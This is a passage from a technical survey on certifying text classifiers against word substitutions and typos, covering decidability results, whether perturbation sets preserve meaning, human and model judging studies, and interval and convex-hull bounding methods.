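| Hardmax; scores from a small ReLU network; position vectors containing i and 1 + 2 + … + i | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Same, with a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any class that includes the hardmax encoders and runs in polynomial time | At most n, with n written as n strokes | NP-complete |
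| Same | At most n, with n written in binary digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits; softmax or hardmax; position vectors that repeat periodically | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits; arbitrary position vectors | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NEXPTIME allows exponential time for the check. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. The problem in the binary row is harder because a few digits can express a very large length.

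The proof of undecidability uses tiling puzzles. A puzzle consists of a finite set of tiles, a first and a last tile, and lists of which tiles may stand next to or above each other. The text spells out a tiling row by row, with each row one tile longer than the last. Two layers of the encoder compute the row and column of each tile, a third compares neighbouring tiles, and a fourth collects the results. The encoder accepts exactly the valid tilings, and whether a puzzle has one is undecidable. If the encoder instead uses a fixed number of bits, it can distinguish only a limited number of cases, so any sufficiently long accepted text contains a piece that one can remove without changing the output. Therefore, if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length.

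The 2024 proof depends on hardmax and on rich information about positions, and the paper leaves the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) removes both assumptions. It proves that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, no information about positions and no masking (a restriction of attention to earlier or later positions). Averaging over a text gives the share of positions that hold a particular word, and further averaging can multiply such shares, so the network can evaluate polynomials in the word counts. A program that decided satisfiability could therefore decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no program can do. This result again needs precision that can grow with the text. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*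 (2026), the case of one softmax layer is still open.

Decidability alone may be of little practical use. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers in which attention selects exactly one position, with masking allowed. Satisfiability is decidable for these networks, but it is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. They also construct networks whose size grows only polynomially in n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than four billion for n = 5. Testing every text up to some practical length could therefore miss the only strings that such a network misclassifies.

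For recurrent networks, decidability again depends on precision. Bollig's lecture notes (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, include the result that emptiness is undecidable for these networks. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) has a result closer to robustness. For simple ReLU networks that give each string a weight and accept those above a threshold, it is undecidable whether the network accepts at least one string from a set described by a finite automaton. A transducer with a loop describes this kind of set. The paper leaves LSTMs to future work.

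Searching for the worst string is no easier in general. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) that finding the string with the highest weight is undecidable for single-layer ReLU networks with rational weights. If the string is limited to polynomial length, the problem becomes NP-complete, and even good approximations are hard to compute. For state space models, a newer family of sequence models, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) identifies two practical restrictions that make satisfiability decidable.

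A recurrent network that computes with a fixed number of bits is a finite automaton. Bergsträßer and colleagues count 2^(kD) states for a network that carries D numbers of k bits each from one word to the next. A program could run this automaton alongside the one for S(x) and search for a reachable wrong label, so robustness is decidable even when the automaton for S(x) has loops and the set is infinite. But the LSTMs that Zhang and colleagues trained with their checker carry 200 numbers, so at 32 bits each the automaton would have 2^6400 states, too many to enumerate.

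Real classifiers compute with a fixed number of bits, and most transformers accept texts only up to a maximum length. The undecidability results therefore apply to idealised networks. They also do not rule out a sound checker that certifies some inputs and gives no answer on others, as Sälzer and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper.

The obstacle for finite sets is the amount of computation required. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* shows that, for two-layer transformers with finite arithmetic and a limit on input length, deciding whether a given output never occurs on any permitted input is co-NP-complete. A program can quickly check a single input that produces the output and so refutes the claim, but short proofs are not known to exist for every case in which there is no such input.

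For any finite S(x), the question can be answered by enumeration, and the computation required depends mainly on the budget. With a fixed total budget of k edits, the number of strings grows roughly as the k-th power of the text's length. Without a budget, it can grow exponentially. For the 300-letter text under edit distance, raising the radius from one to two multiplies the number of strings by more than seven thousand, and raising it to three multiplies it by about a further five thousand.

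## Whether the allowed strings keep their meaning

In the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a normally trained network correctly labelled positive a film review that began "a dream cast of solid female talent". Two uses of the synonym rule changed this to "a dreaming casting of solid female talent", and the network then labelled the review negative. The rule allows both changes because "dreaming" and "casting" can be nouns and so meet its part-of-speech condition. The edited string therefore belongs to S(x), and the network is not robust on this input. But the new phrase is barely English and its meaning is unclear, although most readers would probably still take it as praise.

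The 2020 paper describes a perturbation space as a set of strings that should receive the same classification, but the language does not enforce this. A checker proves robustness for whatever set the rules produce, so whoever writes the rules has to make sure the set contains only strings that should be classified the same way.

### Two ways to get the set wrong

A specification can admit strings for which y is not the correct label, or it can omit rewordings that the author cares about.

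The set of strings within edit distance one of "The film is now funny" includes "The film is not funny". If a certificate shows that a classifier labels every string in this set positive, the classifier must get the second sentence wrong. The certificate still guarantees the right label for the harmless typos in the set, but a classifier that labels both sentences correctly can't be certified at this distance.

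Even a classifier that labelled every text correctly would fail on any input whose allowed strings include one with a different correct label. Its exhaustive accuracy would be the share of test inputs with no such string. Suppose a sentence has ten words with one listed synonym each, and one listed synonym in twenty reverses the label. If these errors are independent, about 40% of such sentences have at least one bad synonym (1 − 0.95^10). A low exhaustive accuracy may therefore come from a bad word list rather than a fragile network. Training on such a specification is more harmful than testing with it, because it trains the network to give the same label to texts whose correct labels differ.

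Omissions don't make a certificate false, but the certificate gives no information about the missing strings. *CERT-ED* (2024), which certifies classifiers for edit distance, criticises synonym attacks for omitting word insertions and deletions. Certified accuracy under a synonym rule is therefore not a lower bound on accuracy under the rewordings people actually write. Omissions are also harder to notice than invalid strings, because an attack may output an invalid string that someone can read, but a tool that works from S(x) never produces a missing one.

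*NLP Verification* (2024) lists three conditions for a valid edit: the new sentence should be similar in meaning to the old one, it should be grammatical, and people should still give it the same label. The paper concludes that verification loses much of its practical value if the set contains many invalid sentences.

### Why plausible rules produce bad strings

A word's synonyms depend on the sense in which it is used. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by sense, lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" when it means expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" when it means pushing for something. An attack called PWWS merges the lists for different senses, so it can produce "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news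 items that PWWS had altered to mislead a classifier. Of the 26,600 replaced words, 20.2% received a synonym for the sense they had in the text, and 75.4% received a synonym for some other sense. Both figures are uncertain because an automatic tool assigned the senses and made some mistakes.

Other specifications treat the words with the nearest embeddings as synonyms. Chiang and Lee examined the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word, using embeddings that had been adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee describe the remaining 27 as mostly unrelated words, but did not ask people to rate them. Two recent papers on certificates, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025)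 and *S-GBT* (2026), still define a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, and allow every combination across the sentence. How many of these words are real synonyms depends on k and the distance.

Replacing words one at a time also breaks grammatical agreement. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts before and after two synonym attacks. It found "a" or "an" with a plural noun 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions, including "a grates, lanky flick". Bad grammar seldom changes the correct label, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. A model may fail on such a text because the syntax is unlike anything in its training data, as *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) points out.

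Several substitutions together can change a text's meaning even when each one alone preserves it. Suppose a list allows "quiet" to replace "dull" and "slow" to replace "tedious". The phrase "a dull, tedious film" is a complaint, and it remains one after either substitution, as "a quiet, tedious film" or "a dull, slow film". With both substitutions it becomes "a quiet, slow film", which could be a compliment.

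Finally, the same edit can be harmless for one task and harmful for another. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) calls it a subtle change when an attack on a news-topic classifier replaces "Congress" with "Senate". The topic stays the same, but a fact-checking system would need to distinguish the two. One attack that Morris and colleagues studied turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The rest of the sentence still names the film's director, so its topic is unchanged, but the praise is gone. The sentiment classifier switched from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack.

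Replacing a word with a perfect synonym can change the correct label of a text. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its correct label.

### What human readers make of the edits

Morris and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the texts they altered. Both attacks replace words with near neighbours in an embedding space. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had misled a classifier and collected ten ratings per text. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the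 minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose.

The workers often disagreed. On average, only 5.09 of the ten chose the most common of the five answers. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) note that whether a change alters a sentence's meaning depends largely on how a person understands the sentence. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Morris and colleagues observe that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so earlier studies that asked about similarity probably overestimated how well the changes preserved meaning.

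In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) also asked participants to label the texts. They surveyed 378 adults on more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. The texts came from three collections of film and service reviews, and nine word-replacement attacks produced the altered versions. Participants gave the correct sentiment to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They therefore disagreed with the dataset on 28% of the altered texts, but they also disagreed on 11% of the originals, so only about 17 points of the disagreement are due to the attacks.

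The results varied widely between attacks. The last column below gives the average rating of whether the altered text preserves the original meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

| Attack | Source of new words | Correct label (%) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model | 55.4 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 2.09 |
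| TextFooler | Embedding neighbours | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | | 71.86 | 2.11 |
| Original texts | | 88.78 | |

With two possible labels, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so readers could learn little about the original sentiment from the texts altered by BAE and CLARE. Both attacks use words that are likely in that position according to a language model. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that a word can fit its context without preserving the meaning. For example, "The film was" can continue with "brilliant" or with "dull".

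An edited text often keeps its label even when its meaning changes. TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as the originals, but Morris and colleagues' crowdworkers were on average unsure whether its edits preserved the meaning. Another attack in the survey, by Kuleshov and colleagues, kept the label in 86.8% of cases but scored only 2.09 out of 4 for meaning. Whether these attacks count as valid depends on whether an edit must preserve the label or the meaning.

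Both studies rated only texts that a classifier had got wrong. Searching for such texts tends to turn up strings whose correct label has changed, so the percentages may not describe a typical member of S(x). But a certificate has to cover every member, so an accurate classifier cannot be certified if even one member's correct label has changed.

### Language models as judges

Asking people about every string is too slow for large sets, so recent studies often ask a language model and compare a sample of its answers with human ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people judged 150 examples for sameness of meaning. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the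 model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. On this sample, the model was about as good a judge as a second person. Disagreement between people also limits how much a better model could help.

*Brittlebench* (2026) checked whether edited benchmark questions keep their original answers. Human judges agreed with each other in 89.2% of cases, and the model agreed with them in 94.0%. These figures are not corrected for chance. If nearly every edit keeps the answer, judges who reply "yes" by default will still agree nearly every time. For paraphrases, which were rated on a five-point scale, the kappa between GPT-4o and the average human rating was 0.678.

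Automatic scores are much less reliable at judging whether a string keeps its meaning when the string comes from an attack. An attack that has to pass an automatic filter will tend to find strings that the filter wrongly accepts. In a 2024 shared task on misleading fact-checkers and similar classifiers, human raters found that only 11% of one team's altered texts preserved the meaning, according to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024). The automatic score was much higher, partly because it was averaged over the sentences in each text, so one reversed sentence in a long text barely lowered it. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports similar results for another team, whose texts kept the meaning in 7% of cases, changed it in 63% and were nonsense in 30%. That sample came from one dataset, and 96% of it targeted a classifier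 trained to resist attacks, which may have led the search to make more drastic edits.

Judges can also be too strict. Tran had a language model compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts, and it gave misspelt texts low scores. Tran argues that readers can still recover the meaning of such texts. No human ratings settle the question, but a specification that relied on this judge would exclude many ordinary typos. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) instead assumes, without checking each case, that the original labels still apply after edits to spelling and punctuation. That is reasonable for most typos, but not for one that turns "now" into "not".

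Software testers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran 561,297 groups of tests based on 36 rules about how edits to the input should affect a model's output, and false alarms remained a major challenge.

### Repairs that a checker can absorb

The repairs that add the least work for a checker use only the original text. A program can apply them once, before any edit, to give the checker a shorter list of replacements for each position. One such repair requires each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, but it allowed "dreaming casting".

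A context-dependent predicate could assign a sense to each word of x and offer only the synonyms for that sense. It would then keep "commend" as a substitute in "I highly recommend it" and remove "urge". Chiang and Lee recommend this for attacks that use WordNet. For a sentiment classifier, the predicate could also refuse to match words that carry an opinion, such as "riveting". The published code for the 2020 language already allows such conditions. Their quality depends on the tool that assigns the senses, and any word they exclude may have been a valid paraphrase.

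People can also review replacements one at a time. A sentence of twenty words with three synonyms each has sixty versions with one word changed, which a person can read in a few minutes. Reviewers can remove bad synonyms this way, but they miss combinations like "a quiet, slow film".

Smaller budgets limit these combinations and make checking easier, but they still allow a bad synonym that changes the label by itself. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and how often readers gave the correct label, though texts with more changes were less clear and preserved less of the meaning. A smaller budget also excludes more harmless rewordings from the set.

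Another option is to require a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new word. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For vectors of length one,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a minimum cosine of 0.9 is the same condition as a maximum distance of √0.2, or about 0.45. The condition concerns one pair of words at a time, so it too only shortens the lists.

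Such thresholds tend to favor other forms of the same word over synonyms, which explains phrases like "dreaming casting". Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.980 against antonyms, 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.433, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word. A stricter threshold therefore tends to keep "recommends" and discard "commend".

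To test how strict conditions affect an attack, Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for preserved meaning, which had ranged from 3.05 to 3.41 across datasets, rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate against BERT, a widely used transformer, fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews and from 86.6% to 10.6% on short ones. They conclude that current models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the stricter conditions may also have excluded valid replacements that would have misled the classifier, which could explain some of the drop in the success rate.

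The word threshold caused most of the fall in the success rate. On the long reviews, removing only that condition raised the rate back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% for removing only the sentence threshold and 15.0% for removing only the grammar checker. These figures measure success rather than validity, but they suggest that the condition a robustness checker can most easily include has the largest effect.

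### Conditions on the whole sentence

Applying a grammar checker or a sentence-similarity threshold requires the whole edited text. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* also tests the whole text, using a network to check whether each version implies the other. Checking one direction is not enough, since "the film is good but long" implies "the film is good" but not the reverse. With these tests, whether a replacement is allowed at one position depends on the replacements made at the others.

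Checkers exploit the absence of such dependence. In the proof for the 2020 abstraction, Zhang and colleagues write the difference between the embeddings of the edited and original texts as a sum, with one term for each edit:

E(z) − E(x) = Δ1 + … + Δk.

Each term depends only on its own match and replacement, so the checker can list only the strings with one edit and stretch the region around them to cover every combination within the budgets.

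Suppose a condition on the whole sentence excludes "a quiet, slow film" but allows the other three versions. Let a be 0 for "dull" and 1 for "quiet", and let b be 0 for "tedious" and 1 for "slow". A toy network computes a + b and labels the review positive if the result is above 1.5. The three allowed versions give 0, 1 and 1, so the network labels all three negative and is robust. But a and b each range over [0, 1], so interval bounds put the output in [0, 2], and the checker can't certify the network. The box includes the excluded string, as does the stretched region in the 2020 method.

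A grammar condition can make a checker unsound if a programmer applies it too early. Suppose the text is "the film is dull", and one rule changes "film" to "films" while another changes "is" to "are". The condition allows the original and "the films are dull", but neither "the films is dull" nor "the film are dull". If the program filters the one-edit strings by grammar before it builds the region, it removes both of them, so the region contains only the original text and misses "the films are dull".

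The checker can safely ignore the condition when building the region. The resulting certificate is valid, but it also covers the strings that the condition was supposed to remove. Alternatively, the checker can enumerate every combination and run the filter on each, or it can analyse the filter and the classifier together. For the joint analysis, it must prove that every string either fails the filter or receives the label y. When the filter is a neural network, this means bounding two networks at once.

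Some conditions on the whole sentence are easier to check. A checker can enforce an edit budget by counting edits. To enforce a rule that "quiet" and "slow" must not both appear, a checker that tracks its state from left to right could use a few more states to record which word has already occurred. A similarity score from a neural network can't be summarized in a few states this way.

Checking sentence similarity may not be worth the computation either. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news items and compared the sentence embeddings before and after. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Random common words still left it at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set the minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower.

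### Asking only that the label stay correct

We can drop the requirement that meaning be preserved and require only that every string in S(x) have the same correct label as x. The robustness formula needs nothing more, and Dyrmishi and colleagues define validity in the same way. This standard allows "dreaming casting" if readers still take the review as praise. It excludes the "wherefore" case, where the label changes even though the meaning stays the same. It also suits many security problems, since a hateful message that no longer reads as hateful has lost its purpose.

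It is also practical to check whether rewritten text keeps its label. For *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), annotators judged the truth of 690 claims that a language model had rewritten using 23 persuasion techniques, with 30 claims for each. The study dropped every technique that kept the original verdict in 80% of cases or fewer. The remaining fifteen kept it in 90.22% of cases. That figure is probably a little high, because it appears to come from the same claims used to select the techniques, but the procedure gives each rewriting rule a measured error rate.

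The main objection is that the correct label can rule out strings but is not enough to decide which to include. Every favourable review of any film has the same correct label as x. If S(x) contained them all, the property would require perfect accuracy on favourable reviews, regardless of how much they differed from x. An exact rule for which strings keep the label would be a perfect classifier and would make the network unnecessary. The specification still needs some notion of closeness, such as synonym substitution or a limit on typos, to determine which strings to consider.

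Results under this standard are also easy to mistake for evidence that meaning is preserved. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators labeled only the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym substitution. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of original sentences and 71% of sentences constructed by the attack, but the paper reports these as shares that "maintain the same meaning". A certificate based on this standard supports a claim about sentiment under certain word changes, but not a claim that the classifier is stable under paraphrase.

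### Where equivalence has a definition

Program code avoids part of this problem. Two programs are equivalent if, on every input, they either return the same output or both run forever. No program can decide equivalence in every case, but an author can prove once that a particular rule always produces an equivalent program, so nobody needs to rate the edited programs one by one. For example, renaming a local variable from "total" to "t" is safe if "t" has no other use in that part of the program. Inserting a statement that never runs is also safe.

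But renaming has to change every occurrence of the variable together, so the positions depend on each other, as with "films" and "are". Equivalence preserves the label only if the label depends on what the program computes. Renaming should not change a prediction of whether a program can return a negative number, but it may reasonably change a prediction of who wrote the program or how readable it is.

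## Checking rules that keep the length of the text

Length-preserving rules keep an edited text aligned with the original, so a checker can describe the whole perturbation space position by position. Two 2019 papers did this for rules that exchange single symbols, and Zhang and colleagues extended the method to other length-preserving rules in 2020.

### Fixed substitution sets

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word a fixed list of substitutes and let any number of words change at once. The list held up to eight near neighbours of the word in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. At test time, they used a language model to remove substitutes that made the text much less likely. They compared each substitute with the original text, so the choice at one position never depended on the choice at another. On IMDB,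 a collection of long film reviews, the median review still had 10^31 permitted versions.

For each position, their checker takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words and propagates intervals through the network. The specification has no budget limiting how many words may change, so letting every word change at once is not a problem here.

LSTMs and attention layers need one more step, because they multiply quantities that both vary. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. If one value lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the other in [−1, 2], the product lies in [−0.6, 1.2]. In softmax, a position's weight is largest when its score is at its upper bound and all other scores are at their lower bounds.

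Jia and colleagues trained their networks to minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss (the training error) and the checker's upper bound on the worst loss. They began with narrow boxes and widened them during training. With full-sized boxes from the start, certified accuracy for the convolutional network was five points lower. These are the results on 1,000 IMDB reviews, where the attack was a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and combined candidate texts:

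| Network | Training | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional | With random permitted variants | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Convolutional | With bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Averaged word vectors | With bounds | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| LSTM | With bounds | 64.7 | 63.0 |

No one could enumerate these sets, but the two accuracies show that the exhaustive accuracy of the best network is between 74.2% and 75.0%. The certificates took five seconds in total, while the attack took more than three hours. The LSTM did worse, possibly because its bounds loosen as they pass through a long chain of operations.

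Training for robustness lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on its training data, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

Another task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Only the second sentence could change. An attention-based network had a certified accuracy of 72.4% and an accuracy under attack of 73.7%.

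They also considered getting robustness without any bounds by giving all interchangeable words the same embedding. But each word's neighbours have other neighbours, and following these links put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Adding a budget

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certified shallow convolutional networks against up to δ synonym substitutions or up to δ keyboard typos. They used film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and news items on four topics from AG News. At the values of δ given below, each text had few enough altered versions to enumerate, although one sentence had 1,436,026.

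| Task and budget | Training | Ordinary | Attack (HotFlip) | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Same | HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Same | With bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Same | HotFlip | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Same | With bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, 2 typos | Normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
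| Same | HotFlip | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| Same | With bounds | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

Training with bounds helped most where the sets were largest. Compared with training on HotFlip's strings, it raised exhaustive accuracy by two points against synonyms and by 47 points against typos in film reviews.

The same rows show how much HotFlip can miss. It estimates the effect of an edit from the gradient ∇L of the loss L with respect to the embeddings:

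L(z) − L(x) ≈ ∇L · (E(z) − E(x)),

where E(x) is the list of the embeddings of all symbols in x, written as one long vector. Suppose "movie" has the value 0.1, "film" has 0.15, and the gradient at that position is 4. The estimated rise in the loss is then 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to score every possible edit this way. To combine edits, HotFlip keeps the k most promising strings and extends each of them.

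The estimate assumes that the loss has a constant slope between the two embeddings, which is a poor assumption when they are far apart. In one case listed by Huang and colleagues, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times ." turned a negative prediction positive. The sentence had 2,951 versions with up to three typos, and HotFlip found none that changed the prediction, although this one needs only one typo.

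A network can be robust on many more inputs than the checker certifies, even after training with bounds. For three synonyms, Zhang quotes a certified accuracy of 44.5% for Huang and colleagues' network, whose exhaustive accuracy was 76.5%. Huang and colleagues suspected that synonyms were too far apart in the embedding space. When they switched to embeddings that pull synonyms together, they could certify up to 33.2% more inputs.

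### The convex hull

When a budget limits how many words can be replaced, using one box per position covers a larger region than necessary, because it includes the text with every word replaced. Huang and colleagues used a different region, and Zhang and colleagues generalised it to specifications with several length-preserving rules, including rules that change two positions together, such as a swap.

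Let D = δ1 + … + δn be the sum of the budgets, and let z1, …, zM be the strings that a single application of a single rule can produce from x. For each of them, take its difference from x and multiply it by D:

v0 = E(x),
vm = E(x) + D · (E(zm) − E(x)), for m = 1, …, M.

The region is the convex hull of v0, …, vM, which is the set of all weighted averages of these points with nonnegative weights.

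In Huang and colleagues' experiments on AG News, a text had at most 722 versions with a budget of one and at most 260,282 with a budget of two. But the hull for a budget of two has only about 722 corners.

To prove that the hull is sound, Zhang and colleagues show that it contains the embedding of every string in S(x). Take a string z with k edits, where k is at most D. The edits don't overlap and none of them shifts the rest of the text, so

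E(z) = E(x) + Δ1 + … + Δk,

where each Δi is the difference that the i-th edit makes on its own. Each E(x) + D · Δi is a corner of the hull. Give each of these k corners the weight 1/D, and give E(x) the remaining weight, 1 − k/D. The weighted average is

(1 − k/D) · E(x) + (1/D) · Σ (E(x) + D · Δi) = E(x) + Σ Δi = E(z).

So E(z) lies in the hull. Multiplying by D lets the hull include several edits at once, because the weights of 1/D would otherwise shrink each edit to a fraction of its size.

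The proof also requires each symbol's embedding to be independent of the neighbouring symbols. Huang and colleagues exclude contextual embeddings, which another network computes from the whole sentence, because one edit could change the vectors at every position.

### When to take the bounds

Interval bound propagation works on intervals, so the checker has to put a box around the hull at some point. Whether it does this before or after the first layer makes a large difference.

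Suppose a text has ten positions, all with the value 0. A rule can move any of them to 1, the total budget is 2, and the first layer adds up the ten values. S(x) has 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 members, and the layer outputs 0, 1 or 2 on them. Here are three ways to bound that output:

| Method | Bounds on the sum |
|---|---|
| Pass the corners of the hull through the layer, then take the smallest and largest output | [0, 2] |
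| Use a separate interval for each position | [0, 10] |
| Put a box around the hull, then apply the layer | [0, 20] |

The hull's eleven corners are the original and ten points that each have a 2 in one position and 0 in all the others. The layer turns the original into 0 and the other corners into 2, so the first method gives exactly the right range. Separate intervals allow all ten positions to be 1 together. The third method is the worst because it draws a box around corners that have already been doubled. This allows all ten positions to be 2 together, which gives an output ten times the true maximum.

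The first method works because the layer is affine, meaning that it multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. An affine function takes its smallest and largest values over a convex hull at the hull's corners, so the checker can ignore the other points. This still holds when an activation function such as ReLU follows the layer, because ReLU never decreases as its input grows.

For other layers, checking the corners can give a false certificate. Suppose a layer multiplies the values at two positions, both values are 0, and the budget is 2. The corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the product is 0 at each of them. But increasing both values by 1 gives (1, 1), whose product is 1. The check therefore can't be used when the first layer multiplies information from different positions, as attention does. A convolution is allowed because it computes weighted sums over a few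 neighbouring symbols, which makes it affine.

Jia and colleagues found a similar effect in their own networks, which first transform each word's vector with a learned affine layer and a ReLU. Computing the bounds after this transformation let training arrange the vectors so that a box fitted them closely. No convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data when they computed the bounds before the transformation or left the transformation out.

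The hull is exact in the ten-position example partly because every edit has the same effect. Suppose instead that the first position can move to 1 and the other nine only to 0.1. With a budget of 2, the true maximum of the sum is 1.1. The hull gives a bound of 2 because it doubles the one large change, while separate intervals give 1.9. So the hull can be looser than the intervals it is meant to improve on. Both bounds are sound, so a checker could compute both and keep the tighter one.

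Summing the budgets loses information too. If a specification allows two swaps and two typos, D is 4, and the hull contains every string with four typos.

Narrow windows loosen the bounds further in convolutional networks. Suppose the first layer adds the ten values in five separate pairs, and the second layer adds the five results. The hull gives each pair the range [0, 2], since both edits might fall in it. After that, the checker keeps only the intervals and not the fact that the five pairs share one budget, so the second layer's output gets the range [0, 10], the same as with separate intervals from the start. This may partly explain why the bounds for normally trained networks are so loose.

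### Why insertions and deletions do not fit

The soundness proof adds up the effects of single edits, and a deletion breaks that sum by moving everything after it. Take "to the movie", with one deletion of "to" or "the" and one replacement of "movie" by "film". Let "to", "the" and the padding symbol at the end have the value 0, "movie" the value 1 and "film" the value 2. The relevant vectors are:

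- the original, "to the movie": (0, 0, 1);
- after a deletion, "the movie" or "to movie": (0, 1, 0);
- after the replacement, "to the film": (0, 0, 2);
- after both, "the film" or "to film": (0, 2, 0).

The deletion alone changes the original by (0, 1, −1), and the replacement alone changes it by (0, 0, 1). Adding both changes to the original gives (0, 1, 1), which matches none of the strings, because the replacement still changes the third position even though the deletion has moved "film" to the second.

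With D = 2, the corners of the hull would be (0, 0, 1), (0, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 3). If the first layer doubles the second value and adds the third, it outputs 1, 3 and 3 on these corners, so the checker would report a range of [1, 3]. The real output for "the film" is 4, which is outside this range, so a certificate from this calculation could be false.

Insertions cause the same problem in the opposite direction. The problem disappears only in a network that ignores word order and adds up the word vectors, because deleting a word then subtracts its vector regardless of the word's position. For other networks, Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to later work.

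### Searching some rules and enclosing others

Zhang and colleagues wanted to train networks on specifications that mix both sorts of rule. Their method is called A3T, short for augmented abstract adversarial training. For each training text x, it works as follows:

1. The user divides the specification into a part to search and a part to enclose.
2. A search applies the first part to x and keeps the k strings with the highest loss.
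3. Around each of these strings, the method builds the hull for the second part and propagates it through the network, which gives an upper bound on the loss in that region.
4. Training reduces the largest of these bounds, together with the ordinary loss on x.

If the first part duplicates words and the second replaces them with synonyms, the search might pick "This house house is nice" for the text "This house is nice". The hull around it then also covers the versions with "pleasant" and "enjoyable" in place of "nice".

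The loss that A3T computes can be lower than the true worst-case loss, because the search can miss the most harmful duplication, or higher, because the hull contains points that correspond to no string.

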